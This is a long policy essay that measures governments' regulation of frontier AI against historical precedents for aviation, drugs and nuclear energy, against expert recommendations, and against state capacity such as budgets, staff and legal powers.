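The United States responded to nuclear energy much faster than governments did collectively. Congress put nuclear work under a civilian commission with a law of 1 August 1946, just under a year after Hiroshima, but governments took more than a decade to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 1957. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved thought they could not stop it, and they built the controls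 that states would accept, which were weaker than the best available.

Biologists working with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) agreed on precautions before anyone was hurt, at a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) treats this as a model of targeted regulation that let an industry flourish. But the scientists at Asilomar were a small academic group who knew that Congress was considering legislation. They also left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union later used the same techniques in a large weapons programme.

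The same paper praises the American government for regulating the internet lightly. Ramzanali and Lenhart think this was a mistake and that the harm from it is still growing.

| Technology | Clock starts | Rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (US) | First powered flight, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 22 years |
| Medicines (US) | Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | 8 months |
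| Cars (US) | First commercial sales, 1896 | Federal vehicle safety law, 1966 | 70 years |
| Nuclear energy (US) | Hiroshima, 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 year |
| Nuclear energy (international) | Hiroshima, 1945 | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | 12 years |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | First splicing experiments, 1972 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 4 years |

### The first rules on AI

Against most of these cases, the first reactions to ChatGPT look very quick.

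| Step | Date | Days after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 120 |
| China's draft rules | 11 April 2023 | 132 |
| China's final rules published | 13 July 2023 | 225 |
| China's rules in force | 15 August 2023 | 258 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 334 |
| Political agreement on the EU AI Act | 8 December 2023 | 373 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 |
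| California's SB 53 in force | 1 January 2026 | 1,128 |

The Chinese dates need some care because the government drafted its rules, finalised them and brought them into force on separate dates. The draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), is dated 11 April. The law firm Cooley (2023) dates the final text to 13 July, a month before it took effect, and notes that officials had by then dropped some of the draft's stricter demands, such as checking users' real identities.

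Four major governments acted on AI within about a year, compared with 22 years for aviation and 70 for cars. An optimist can fairly cite this comparison, but it depends on three choices, and different choices can reverse the result.

### When the clock starts

The 22 years for aviation are counted from an experiment on a beach that hardly anyone saw, while the AI figures are counted from the launch of a finished product for the general public. A closer match for ChatGPT's launch might be the moment when flying became a business. Downs gives a good candidate, the Kelly Act of February 1925, which handed airmail to private contractors and drew large investors into aviation. The Air Commerce Act followed about 15 months later, which is only three months longer than the European Union took to reach its agreement after ChatGPT's launch.

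The response time for AI can also be measured from an earlier event, OpenAI's 2020 release of GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). The European duties on such models came more than five years after that release.

The European case is odd because the law was under way before the product existed. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. The member states adopted their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, but the text they adopted bears the date 25 November. Splitting the lag into two parts makes this easier to see:

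total lag = time to recognise the problem + time from recognition to a binding rule

For the European Union and ChatGPT, that gives −19 + 51 = 32 months. The first number is negative because officials proposed a law on AI 19 months before ChatGPT arrived. Their draft did not cover general-purpose models, though, so whether this counts as an early start depends partly on definition. European officials saw early that AI would need rules, but then took 51 months to put binding duties on the models that now worry people most.

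### What counts as a rule

Several of the early dates do not mark new rules. Italy applied a privacy regulation that had been in force since 2018. Its order was provisional, and the regulator offered to suspend it if OpenAI met a list of demands by 30 April (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*). The EU agreement of 8 December 2023 was a political deal (ERA Portal Austria, *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023) and had no legal force until the legislators adopted the text the next year. Biden's order required developers to report their tests, but Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. China's rules have been binding since day 258, though they deal mostly with what chatbots may say.

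If only binding duties aimed at the gravest dangers of frontier AI count, the list starts at day 976 in Europe and day 1,128 in California. There is no such date yet for the American federal government.

How quickly governments responded to older technologies also depends on what counts as a response. Connecticut regulated flying in 1911, and Britain passed its first air navigation law that year, less than eight years after the first powered flight. If only a dedicated federal safety agency counts, the American response took 55 years, until 1958. American nuclear power had a regulator almost at once, but that body also had to promote the industry, and an independent one did not open until 1975. Counting every early gesture on AI but only mature statutes on aviation biases the comparison in favour of today's governments.

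### Years or doublings

Four years is a short time for a legislature and a very long time in AI. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American telecommunications regulator, argued in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that older technologies spread slowly enough for the law to catch up. His example is the spindle of the first Industrial Revolution, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. If AI moves much faster than that, the fair measure of lag is how far the technology advances while governments prepare their rules:

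lag in doublings = lag ÷ time the technology takes to double in capability

One measure of capability in aviation is the official speed record, which rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 448 km/h in 1924. That is a nearly 11-fold increase, or one doubling about every 5.3 years. At that rate, speed would have doubled just over four times in the 22.4 years before the Air Commerce Act.

For AI, the best-known estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) tracks the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months in the most recent data. The European duties came after four and a half doublings at the seven-month rate, or eight at the four-month rate. The European Union took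 two decades less than the aviation law did in calendar time, but counted in doublings it took at least as long and may have taken twice as long. The American federal government has gone 48 months without a statute, which is 12 doublings at the four-month rate.

Distance may be a better measure of progress in aviation than speed, because it is the nearest equivalent to METR's figure, which concerns how long a system can keep going before it fails. The Wrights' longest flight on their first day covered 852 feet. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew 1,890 miles across the Atlantic without landing. The distance had doubled more than 13 times in fifteen and a half years, or about once every 14 months, before Congress passed any law regulating aviation.

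| Technology and measure | Doubling time | Lag | Doublings before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, top speed | 5.3 years | 22.4 years | 4 |
| Aviation, longest flight | 14 months, up to 1919 | 22.4 years | At least 13 |
| AI task length, EU duties | 4 months | 32 months | 8 |
| AI task length, US federal statute | 4 months | 48 months so far | 12 so far |

On distance, the European Union has done better than the legislators of the 1920s, and Congress is about to do as badly as they did. Congress may also reach aviation's figure of 13 sooner than the table suggests. METR estimated in November 2026 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. If that means a doubling every two months, Congress will pass 13 before spring.

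None of these doublings measures danger directly. A plane that flies twice as far is not twice as likely to kill someone, and a model could double its task length several times with little effect on safety until one more doubling lets it break into a power company's network. The calculation does show that measuring the response only in years makes governments look better than they should when the technology is moving fast, though not exactly how much better.

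### The sandwich shop

Critics of AI policy also compare AI with other industries, but they reach the opposite conclusion. In September 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a London audience that sandwiches were much more regulated than AI systems (Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, made the same comparison in Fortune (2025). He said that a new sandwich shop near Times Square has to satisfy officials before it sells anything, while AI companies are "basically not regulated at all". By October 2026 an industry executive had made a similar comparison, as Dent (2026) reported in *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*.

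The American AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million while the FDA's was $6.7 billion, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, which summarises a 2024 paper in *Science* by 25 researchers.

These comparisons measure AI against industries whose regulation took a long time to develop. People sold food for thousands of years before the United States had a national law on its purity, and today's kitchen inspections developed over a century of poisonings and court cases. The FDA was still much smaller than it is now during the sulfanilamide crisis, more than thirty years after the 1906 Act, when it had a field force of about 239 inspectors and chemists. An optimist can reasonably object that nobody should expect oversight of AI, in its fourth year, to match oversight of food, which is in its second century.

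But AI's youth explains only part of the gap. A bad sandwich shop may make people on one street ill, so sandwich shops need little regulation. A chatbot can reach a hundred million people within months of its launch, so the public doesn't get the slow introduction it had with cars. Russell's other example in the same talk, an untested aeroplane, has better historical support. On 7 December 1926, less than seven months after Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, a government inspector examined a new Stinson aircraft before the maker delivered it. The following year, any plane carrying goods or passengers between states needed a federal licence. As of 2026, no American law requires anything comparable for a frontier model. Aviation is a better comparison for critics to use than sandwich shops, because it had stricter rules in 1927, when the industry was tiny, than frontier AI has now.

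### Rules before a disaster

Drug law fits the common belief that governments regulate only after a catastrophe. AI seems to be an exception, since governments wrote their first AI rules without a mass casualty event. Before ChatGPT existed, *Accountability in AI* (2021) estimated that AI had gone from general principles to European proposals about twice as fast as data protection had. It presented this speed as partly a concern, because weak early rules can give a false sense of security until a scandal turns the public against the technology, and nobody may ever know whether acting early helped.

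Acting before a technology causes harm is less of a break with the past than it seems. The scientists at Asilomar also did so, and Congress had several aviation bills before it in peacetime. In aviation, though, an accident helped: the Navy airship Shenandoah broke up in a storm in September 1925, and the public row that followed led Coolidge to take up aviation policy.

Light rules often precede a disaster and strict ones follow it. The 1906 food and drug law did not require companies to test medicines for safety. Congress added that requirement in 1938, after the sulfanilamide deaths. It did not make companies prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites that sedative as the cause of severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. Most current AI rules, which require documents, reports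 and published plans, look like the light rules at the start of that sequence. The toughest American action on AI so far, the June 2026 restrictions on new models, came after Anthropic warned about what Mythos could do to other people's software. Unlike the 1938 law, it did not follow deaths. But it is still unclear whether governments will impose strict licensing on AI without a disaster, because hardly any have done so.

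Industries have asked for regulation before. The airlines of the 1920s lobbied for it because they wanted customers and insurance. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, says that industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation, and takes the AI companies' requests as proof that the debate over whether to act should be finished. But AI companies have motives of their own. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were by June calling his improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed. A predictable federal law might suit them better. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), points to other things the companies want, including an exemption from laws against collusion and a ban on state rules.

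Aviation suggests that a law can protect the public and also favor the industry it regulates. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made flying safer, but the first head of the new aviation branch, William MacCracken, who had drafted much of the Act, was friendly to the industry. After leaving office, he helped run the meetings at which three large airlines got most of the airmail routes, and the Senate later held him in contempt for refusing to testify about those meetings.

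### Commissions as a way out of deadlock

Baird, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, wants Congress to appoint a commission on AI that would make its first report within six months. She cites two precedents, the commission that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first recommended in 1996 that the agencies pay more attention to threats such as terrorism, but the attacks still came five years later. Big changes followed only after the second commission had investigated the attacks.

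The President's Aircraft Board of 1925, which Baird does not mention, is a more encouraging case. Coolidge put his old friend Dwight Morrow, a banker, in charge. The board first met in late September, heard 99 witnesses and reported before the end of the year. Bills had failed for several years before that, but Coolidge signed the aviation law less than eight months after the board first met.

In Downs's account, the board worked because Coolidge chose members who were unlikely to suggest anything radical, told congressional leaders that he wanted a law that followed the report and went no further, and had a larger majority in the new Congress. Coolidge used the board partly to head off General Billy Mitchell, who wanted a single government department for all aviation. A president who wanted weak AI rules could use a commission in the same way. Congress has already tried an AI commission,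 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it set up in 2018. The commission's final report in 2021 dealt mainly with competition with China and military uses, and no law on frontier safety came out of it.

### Whether the past sets too low a bar

The most serious objection to this standard is that many past responses were failures. A government could meet it by acting on AI only after seventy years and well over a million deaths, as its predecessors did with cars. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, make this point about the internet by comparing it to technical debt, the shortcuts in old code that make each new feature harder to add. They argue that American officials never regulated the main online markets and kept stretching laws written for other industries. The same companies' data, cloud services and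 app stores now support AI, so Congress has to deal with the old problems and the new ones together. If they are right, the light regulation that *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* recommends as a precedent is one reason the present task is so hard.

One reply is to compare AI only with technologies that were governed successfully. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* attributes a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety partly to stricter rules and international protocols. Better engines, radar and jets also contributed, and the paper does not separate their effects from those of the rules. The control of nuclear weapons has been a partial success. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, but only ten countries have ever built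 or acquired the weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Vermeer attributes much of this success to the control of physical materials such as uranium. Governments can monitor large computing centres in a similar way, but a finished model is a file that anyone can copy.

Even the successes took decades of trial and error, and the errors were survivable. In 1937 inspectors tracked down all but about six of the 240 gallons of elixir that the sulfanilamide company had made. Nobody can recall a model that way once its files are on computers around the world. After an accident with a more capable system, a government might not be able to pass a law like the one from 1938. The historical record is a reasonable guide for harms like fraud or biased hiring software, where people can repair the damage and legislators can learn from it, but a poor one for an existential catastrophe, because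 every case in it comes from a society that survived and could still regulate.

### The verdict

By the ordinary historical standard, the government response to AI is adequate so far, and in its first year it was faster than the response to most earlier technologies. Four major governments acted within 373 days, before any disaster, and binding European duties on the most capable models arrived in under three years.

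The government response looks less adequate once the comparison allows for the speed of AI. Europe still compares reasonably well with the aviation legislators of the 1920s, depending on which kind of progress one counts, but the American federal government does not. It has passed no statute in about 12 doublings, whereas Congress, after its own long delay, acted in 1926 and made licences compulsory within a year. An optimist who relies on history should therefore expect a federal law with real force in 2027. If the new Congress lets the current bills die, as earlier Congresses did with aviation bills, the comparison with the past will start to favour the pessimists.

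## Measuring the response against what experts recommended

Expert advice gives legislators specific laws to pass, whereas an estimate of the risk can show only that governments are doing too little, and a comparison with aviation only that they are late. Using expert advice as the standard also suits people who distrust their own guess about the chance of a catastrophe, because they can leave that judgement to specialists and check only whether officials followed the advice.

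Expert advice has to be specific enough to check whether a government followed it. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 200 people, most of them economists, signed a letter asking policymakers to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards human benefit, which almost any government could say it is doing.

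*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives a far more precise list. *Science* published the short paper on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped found modern AI research, leading Chinese computer scientists, a legal scholar and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They called society's response "incommensurate with the possibility of rapid, transformative progress". According to the University of Oxford, this was the first time such a large, international group of experts had agreed on priorities for governments.

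### The checklist in December 2026

The paper makes nine main requests. In the table, "met" means a binding rule now does what the authors asked. "Partly" means a rule covers some of the request, or a public body does the work with the companies' permission.

| Request | US | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Expert oversight bodies that can act quickly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
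| Incident reports, whistleblower protection, registration, monitoring of supercomputers | Partly | Partly | Unmet | Partly |
| Deep access for outside auditors from the start of development | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unmet |
| Mandatory risk assessment with penalties | Partly | Met | Unmet | Partly |
| Developers must show that a model is safe | Unmet | Partly | Unmet | Partly |
| Clear liability for harm | Unmet | Partly | Unmet | Partly |
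| Rules that tighten automatically as capability grows | Partly | Partly | Unmet | Unmet |
| Powers to license developers and halt development | Partly | Partly | Unmet | Partly |

The recommendation on research funding is the easiest to judge. Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, at a time when only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about it. No government has adopted that share. OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power in 2023, but dissolved the team in the same month the paper came out. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, and the Associated Press found that little had followed.

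Experts wanted oversight bodies to have technical expertise and the authority to act. The American and British institutes have the expertise, but they depend on developers' permission to test models. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself. China's internet regulator has plenty of authority but uses it mainly to regulate content. Experts also wanted these bodies to help bring about international agreements. American and Chinese officials planned to discuss AI before a meeting of their presidents in September 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks*. There is still no treaty on training frontier models.

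Governments know more about frontier development than they did in 2024, though less than the paper asked for. California protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports. European law requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations. China keeps a register of public AI services. The United States has gone backwards on supercomputers, because Trump revoked Biden's order, which made companies report their largest computing clusters.

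Companies have moved faster than governments to give auditors access. The paper called for "white-box" access from the start of development, which would let auditors inspect a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The European Commission can demand access to a model for its own evaluation, but no government has people observing models during development. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI said it would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests models, now had this access, though no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep providing it.

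Europe has the only "met" in the table because the AI Act's duty to assess risks now carries a penalty. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of the most capable models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power for only four months, so the "met" is based on the rule and not on its results. California's law is weaker because the state holds developers to safety plans they write themselves.

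Bengio and colleagues recommended a requirement stricter than an assessment, the safety case that companies must make in aviation and medical devices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product will not cross certain red lines. A frontier model would therefore count as dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise. Europe's voluntary code of practice comes close, since companies that sign it send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, but they do not need the office's approval to release the model. Chinese companies do need approval for public chatbots, but the test is mostly about what the chatbot says.

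Liability law has changed a little. A revised EU directive that makes producers liable for defective software applies from 9 December 2026, although the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. China holds providers responsible for the content their systems generate.

Experts recommended automatic rules as a way around disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Strict requirements would take effect if models reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed, so a sceptic who expects slow progress could agree to them with little burden. The European threshold does trigger extra duties automatically, but it is based on the computing power used to train a model rather than on what the model can do. Trump's Executive Order 14409 uses a better trigger, a test of hacking ability, but it leads only to a voluntary review.

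"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommends that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, to halt it, and to require security that could keep out another state's hackers. It says governments "should build these capacities now". The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but it cannot stop the company from training one. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could get a model taken offline, using powers that Congress had created for other purposes. Britain has no such power over frontier models.

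The United States and China score equally in the table, but China's score overstates its response. China earned most of its marks for rules about what chatbots may tell the public. If only rules about weapons, hacking and loss of control counted, it would score little better than Britain. Two of the American marks, for incident reports and for risk assessment, were earned by a few states, not the federal government.

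### Which experts count

The *Science* paper gives the views of 25 people who signed it because they agreed with it. Officials who consult other specialists hear different views. In September 2026 Brookings, a Washington research institute, asked its scholars whether the existential threat from AI is real and what regulation could do about it, and published the result as *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026).

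Writers for Brookings had already given governments different advice. A July 2025 article argued that policymakers should spend most of their time and energy on risks more urgent than existential ones, and it welcomed the Paris summit's shift in that direction. The summit was therefore a success by that article's advice but a step back by the *Science* checklist. Tom Wheeler, the former telecommunications regulator, argued for binding oversight of frontier developers in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). Later, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he criticised the September accord for letting companies define their own oversight.

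The conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) published two quite different positions on an AI slowdown within about ten days. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts a slowdown if Washington makes a serious effort to get China to show the same restraint. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, tells AI leaders to "look within for solutions" and not leave the problem to politicians. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion on where AI is heading into three camps and advises policymakers to act despite the uncertainty.

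Using the broadest panel available doesn't avoid the choice, because its report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations against which to judge a government. That report is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and some 30 countries backed it. The panel may have made no recommendations because it had to satisfy all those governments, whereas the nine requests came from 25 like-minded authors.

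Disagreement among experts weakens this standard less on points where Chinese and American experts agree, since they have little reason to exaggerate for each other's benefit. Xue Lan, a Chinese co-author of the *Science* paper, discussed the dangers of AI at an event hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. At the same event, according to Pekingnology, the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi said it was "really dangerous" to carry on without scientific evidence of how to keep people safe.

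### When companies ask for rules

Executives at AI companies know the newest models better than academics do, and in 2026 several of them asked for regulation. In June, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to aircraft. He wanted outside testers to examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block any model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

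The calls grew louder in September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned, as quoted by TheWrap, that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". On Saturday 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In his new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said publicly that his company need not wait for a law.

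ABC News reported that Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China and other rivals by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves would be the hardest. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", the Associated Press reported, two weeks before he announced his own voluntary accord.

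In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz divides them into five in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on self-improving AI, and a slower pace overall.

These are interested parties. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators similarly complained that the two companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules.

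The *Science* paper offers a way to test the reasonable suspicion that the companies' advice serves their commercial interests. Two years before Amodei's essay, it recommended outside testing, the power to block a model, strong security and incident reporting, and most of its authors worked at universities. Commercial interest therefore can't be the whole explanation for those four requests. Amodei's June list omits two of the paper's other recommendations, a fixed share of research spending and liability for harm, both of which would cost developers money directly. Critics looking for where the companies' advice is least reliable could start with those omissions.

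### Advice that fits the politics

Experts who want governments to listen often recommend what they think governments will accept. Bengio and colleagues say they want measures that are "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol that looked for "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking whether or not the worst predictions come true. Such advice is useful to a cautious official, but a government could follow all of it and still be unprepared if the pessimists are right.

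Amodei acknowledges with unusual frankness that for years safety advocates, Anthropic included, concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls: "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." Anthropic supported California's SB 53, so when California enacted it in 2025, the state did what one of the world's best-informed companies was asking for. Nine months later, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing and a power to block releases.

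Expert recommendations are a partly circular standard, because if governments seem unwilling to act, experts lower their requests, which governments then find easier to meet. Experts who expect to bargain may instead ask for more than is necessary, and the demand for a third of all research budgets could be an opening bid. Anyone using expert advice as a measure should ask whether the experts were describing what was needed or what they hoped to get.

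### Knowing the danger without knowing the remedy

Experts can be right that AI poses risks and still be wrong about which policies would reduce them. Most of the *Science* paper's authors are experts on how AI works, but that doesn't mean they know how a regulator with ordinary staff would cope with a company that resists inspection. They acknowledge "a lack of consensus" about how the risks arise and how to manage them, and they doubt that governments can quickly acquire the expertise to evaluate models reliably.

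Europe may have met the request for mandatory risk assessment and still be collecting assessments that miss the worst dangers. According to the paper, current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in the laboratory may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further training. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes the same problem as an "evaluation gap" between what tests show and how models behave in use. Amodei gives a similar reason for not asking for strict laws in 2023 and 2024. He argues that nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early legislation might have created paperwork and missed the real threat.

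The experts would answer that ignorance is a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, who know their own systems best. This is fair when a developer can produce the proof. But if no one yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, a strict safety-case rule would amount to a ban on such models, which is a much bigger decision than requiring better documents. Some of the experts might accept such a ban. A government that hesitated would be disagreeing with them about policy, but could still accept everything they say about the danger.

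### A court that enforced a number

A Dutch court has used expert findings almost exactly as this standard requires. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. In *State of the Netherlands v Urgenda* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, which reported in 2007 that developed countries as a group would need to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

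The judges chose the bottom of the range, a 25% cut from 1990 levels. Dutch emissions had been about 220 million tonnes in 1990, so the order set a ceiling of about 165 million for 2020. The government had been aiming for a cut of roughly 20%, which clearly fell short. Emissions in 2020 were just under the ceiling, partly because of the pandemic and a mild winter.

The recommended range rested on political choices as well as science. Governments had chosen the 2°C goal, and the range also depended on a judgement about how much of the burden rich countries should carry. The court held the Dutch government to the range largely because the government had accepted it. States had repeatedly endorsed the range at climate conferences, and the Netherlands itself had once planned a cut of 30% and could not explain why less would be enough.

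In 2023 Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed an international panel on AI safety modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) raised difficulties with the idea and cited a survey that found it was no longer clear "which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible".

A panel alone would not produce a number like 25%, because AI researchers can't measure risk the way climate scientists can. Climate scientists can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, estimate how much warming they will cause, and from that estimate the damage. The closest equivalent in AI is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but nobody can work out how much danger a given number of operations creates. No calculation of risk produced the European Union's threshold, the one in the draft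 treaty for halting superintelligence, or the one-third share in the *Science* paper. The paper justifies its share as "comparable" to spending on capabilities, so anyone judging the response would have no evidence that a third is enough to protect the public and a quarter is not.

Governments also haven't agreed on how much risk from AI they would tolerate, which would be the equivalent of the 2°C goal for climate change. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for a failure that would destroy the plane to happen less than once in a billion flying hours. Bengio and colleagues would let governments set such thresholds for AI. Until they do, an Urgenda-style case against a government over frontier AI would probably fail, even if the judges believed every warning.

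### The verdict

The government response is inadequate when measured against the *Science* paper. Two and a half years after publication, only one of the table's 36 marks is "met". Another 21 are "partly", so governments have not ignored the advice, but the requests that would cost the most or bind companies most tightly are furthest from being met. Europe has done the most and Britain the least, despite the quality of its institute.

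The US response is inadequate even when measured against the executives' recommendations instead of the scientists', since no federal law requires the testing that Amodei asked for in June. Anyone arguing that it is adequate would have to rely on experts who think existential risk deserves less attention or that companies should solve the problem themselves. Some experts hold these views, and this standard does not show that they are wrong.

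The American marks could also change quickly. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as drafted, the United States would meet the recommendations on auditors' access, risk assessment and liability, and would score higher than Europe on paper. It would then need enough inspectors who understand the AI systems they inspect.

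## Measuring the response against what governments are able to do

A government could accept every recommendation in the *Science* paper and still have no staff who can test a frontier model. Some people therefore judge governments only by what they could have done. They are applying the principle philosophers call "ought implies can", which holds that nobody deserves blame for failing to do the impossible. By this principle, Belgium is not negligent for failing to inspect a data centre in Texas, because it has no authority there.

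State capacity is a government's means of carrying out policy. For AI, the most important means are staff, technical skill, money, legal powers and access to information. A shortage of one can waste the others. Officials will learn little about a model if they can demand access but have nobody able to examine it, or if they have excellent engineers but the developer can turn them away. Prabhakar and colleagues add that funding has to continue after a strategy's launch, and that regulators with overlapping mandates need a way to coordinate.

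### Budgets, staff and powers

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist and research director between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The University of Oxford gave the same figure in 2024, so the regular budget has not grown even though the models are far more capable. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that one technical expert costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that price, $10 million pays for 28 experts and leaves nothing for computing power. A temporary federal loan brought the total budget to about $15 million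 in 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office | US Food and Drug Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget | $6.7 billion a year (2024) |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Regular budget would cover about 28 experts | 36 in the unit that evaluates models | About 18,000 before cuts in 2025 |
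| Legal powers over companies | None | None | Demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, impose fines | Refuse approval, inspect factories, seek seizure in court |
| Information | What developers agree to share | What developers agree to share | Documents and model access on demand, incident reports | Trial results before sale, reports of side effects afterwards |

The FDA's budget is 670 times CAISI's, but the ratio exaggerates the gap. The FDA oversees food, medicines and medical devices from many thousands of factories, while perhaps a dozen companies build frontier models. The difference in powers matters more, because a drug company must submit its trial results and wait for approval, whereas AI developers decide what the British and American institutes see.

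Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the European Commission had only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models when it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) describes a letter in which eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030.

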